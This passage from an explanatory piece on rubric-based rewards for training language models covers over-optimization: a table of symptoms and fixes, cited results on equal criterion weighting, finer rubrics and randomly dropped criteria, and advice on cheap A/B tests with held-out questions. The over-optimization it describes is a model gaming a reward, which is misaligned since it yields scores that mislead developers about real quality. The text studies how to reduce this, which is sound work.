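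| The total rises while one kind of criterion falls | The weights | Give each kind of criterion equal influence |
| Nearly every answer meets the criteria | Criteria that are too easy | Write criteria that separate the best answers from good ones |

Some evidence supports the last two changes. Xia and colleagues gave each kind of criterion equal influence and raised the average late-training score on a chat benchmark from 67.4 to 72.5. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trace over-optimization to rewards that don't distinguish excellent answers from merely great ones. They report that rubrics designed to make this distinction substantially reduced over-optimization.

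Leaving out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step also makes shortcuts less reliable. In Yang and colleagues' science runs, leaving out about half the criteria reduced the post-peak decline from 21.5 points to 16.4 but didn't prevent it.

A developer can test a repair with little compute by briefly training two copies of the same version, one with the old rubric and one with the new. *RARE* did this for three styles of video script, and after 20 steps the revised rubric had produced better scripts in all three. The final comparison should use questions not used in the earlier checks, because choosing the best of many versions on one set of questions makes the winner look better than it is.
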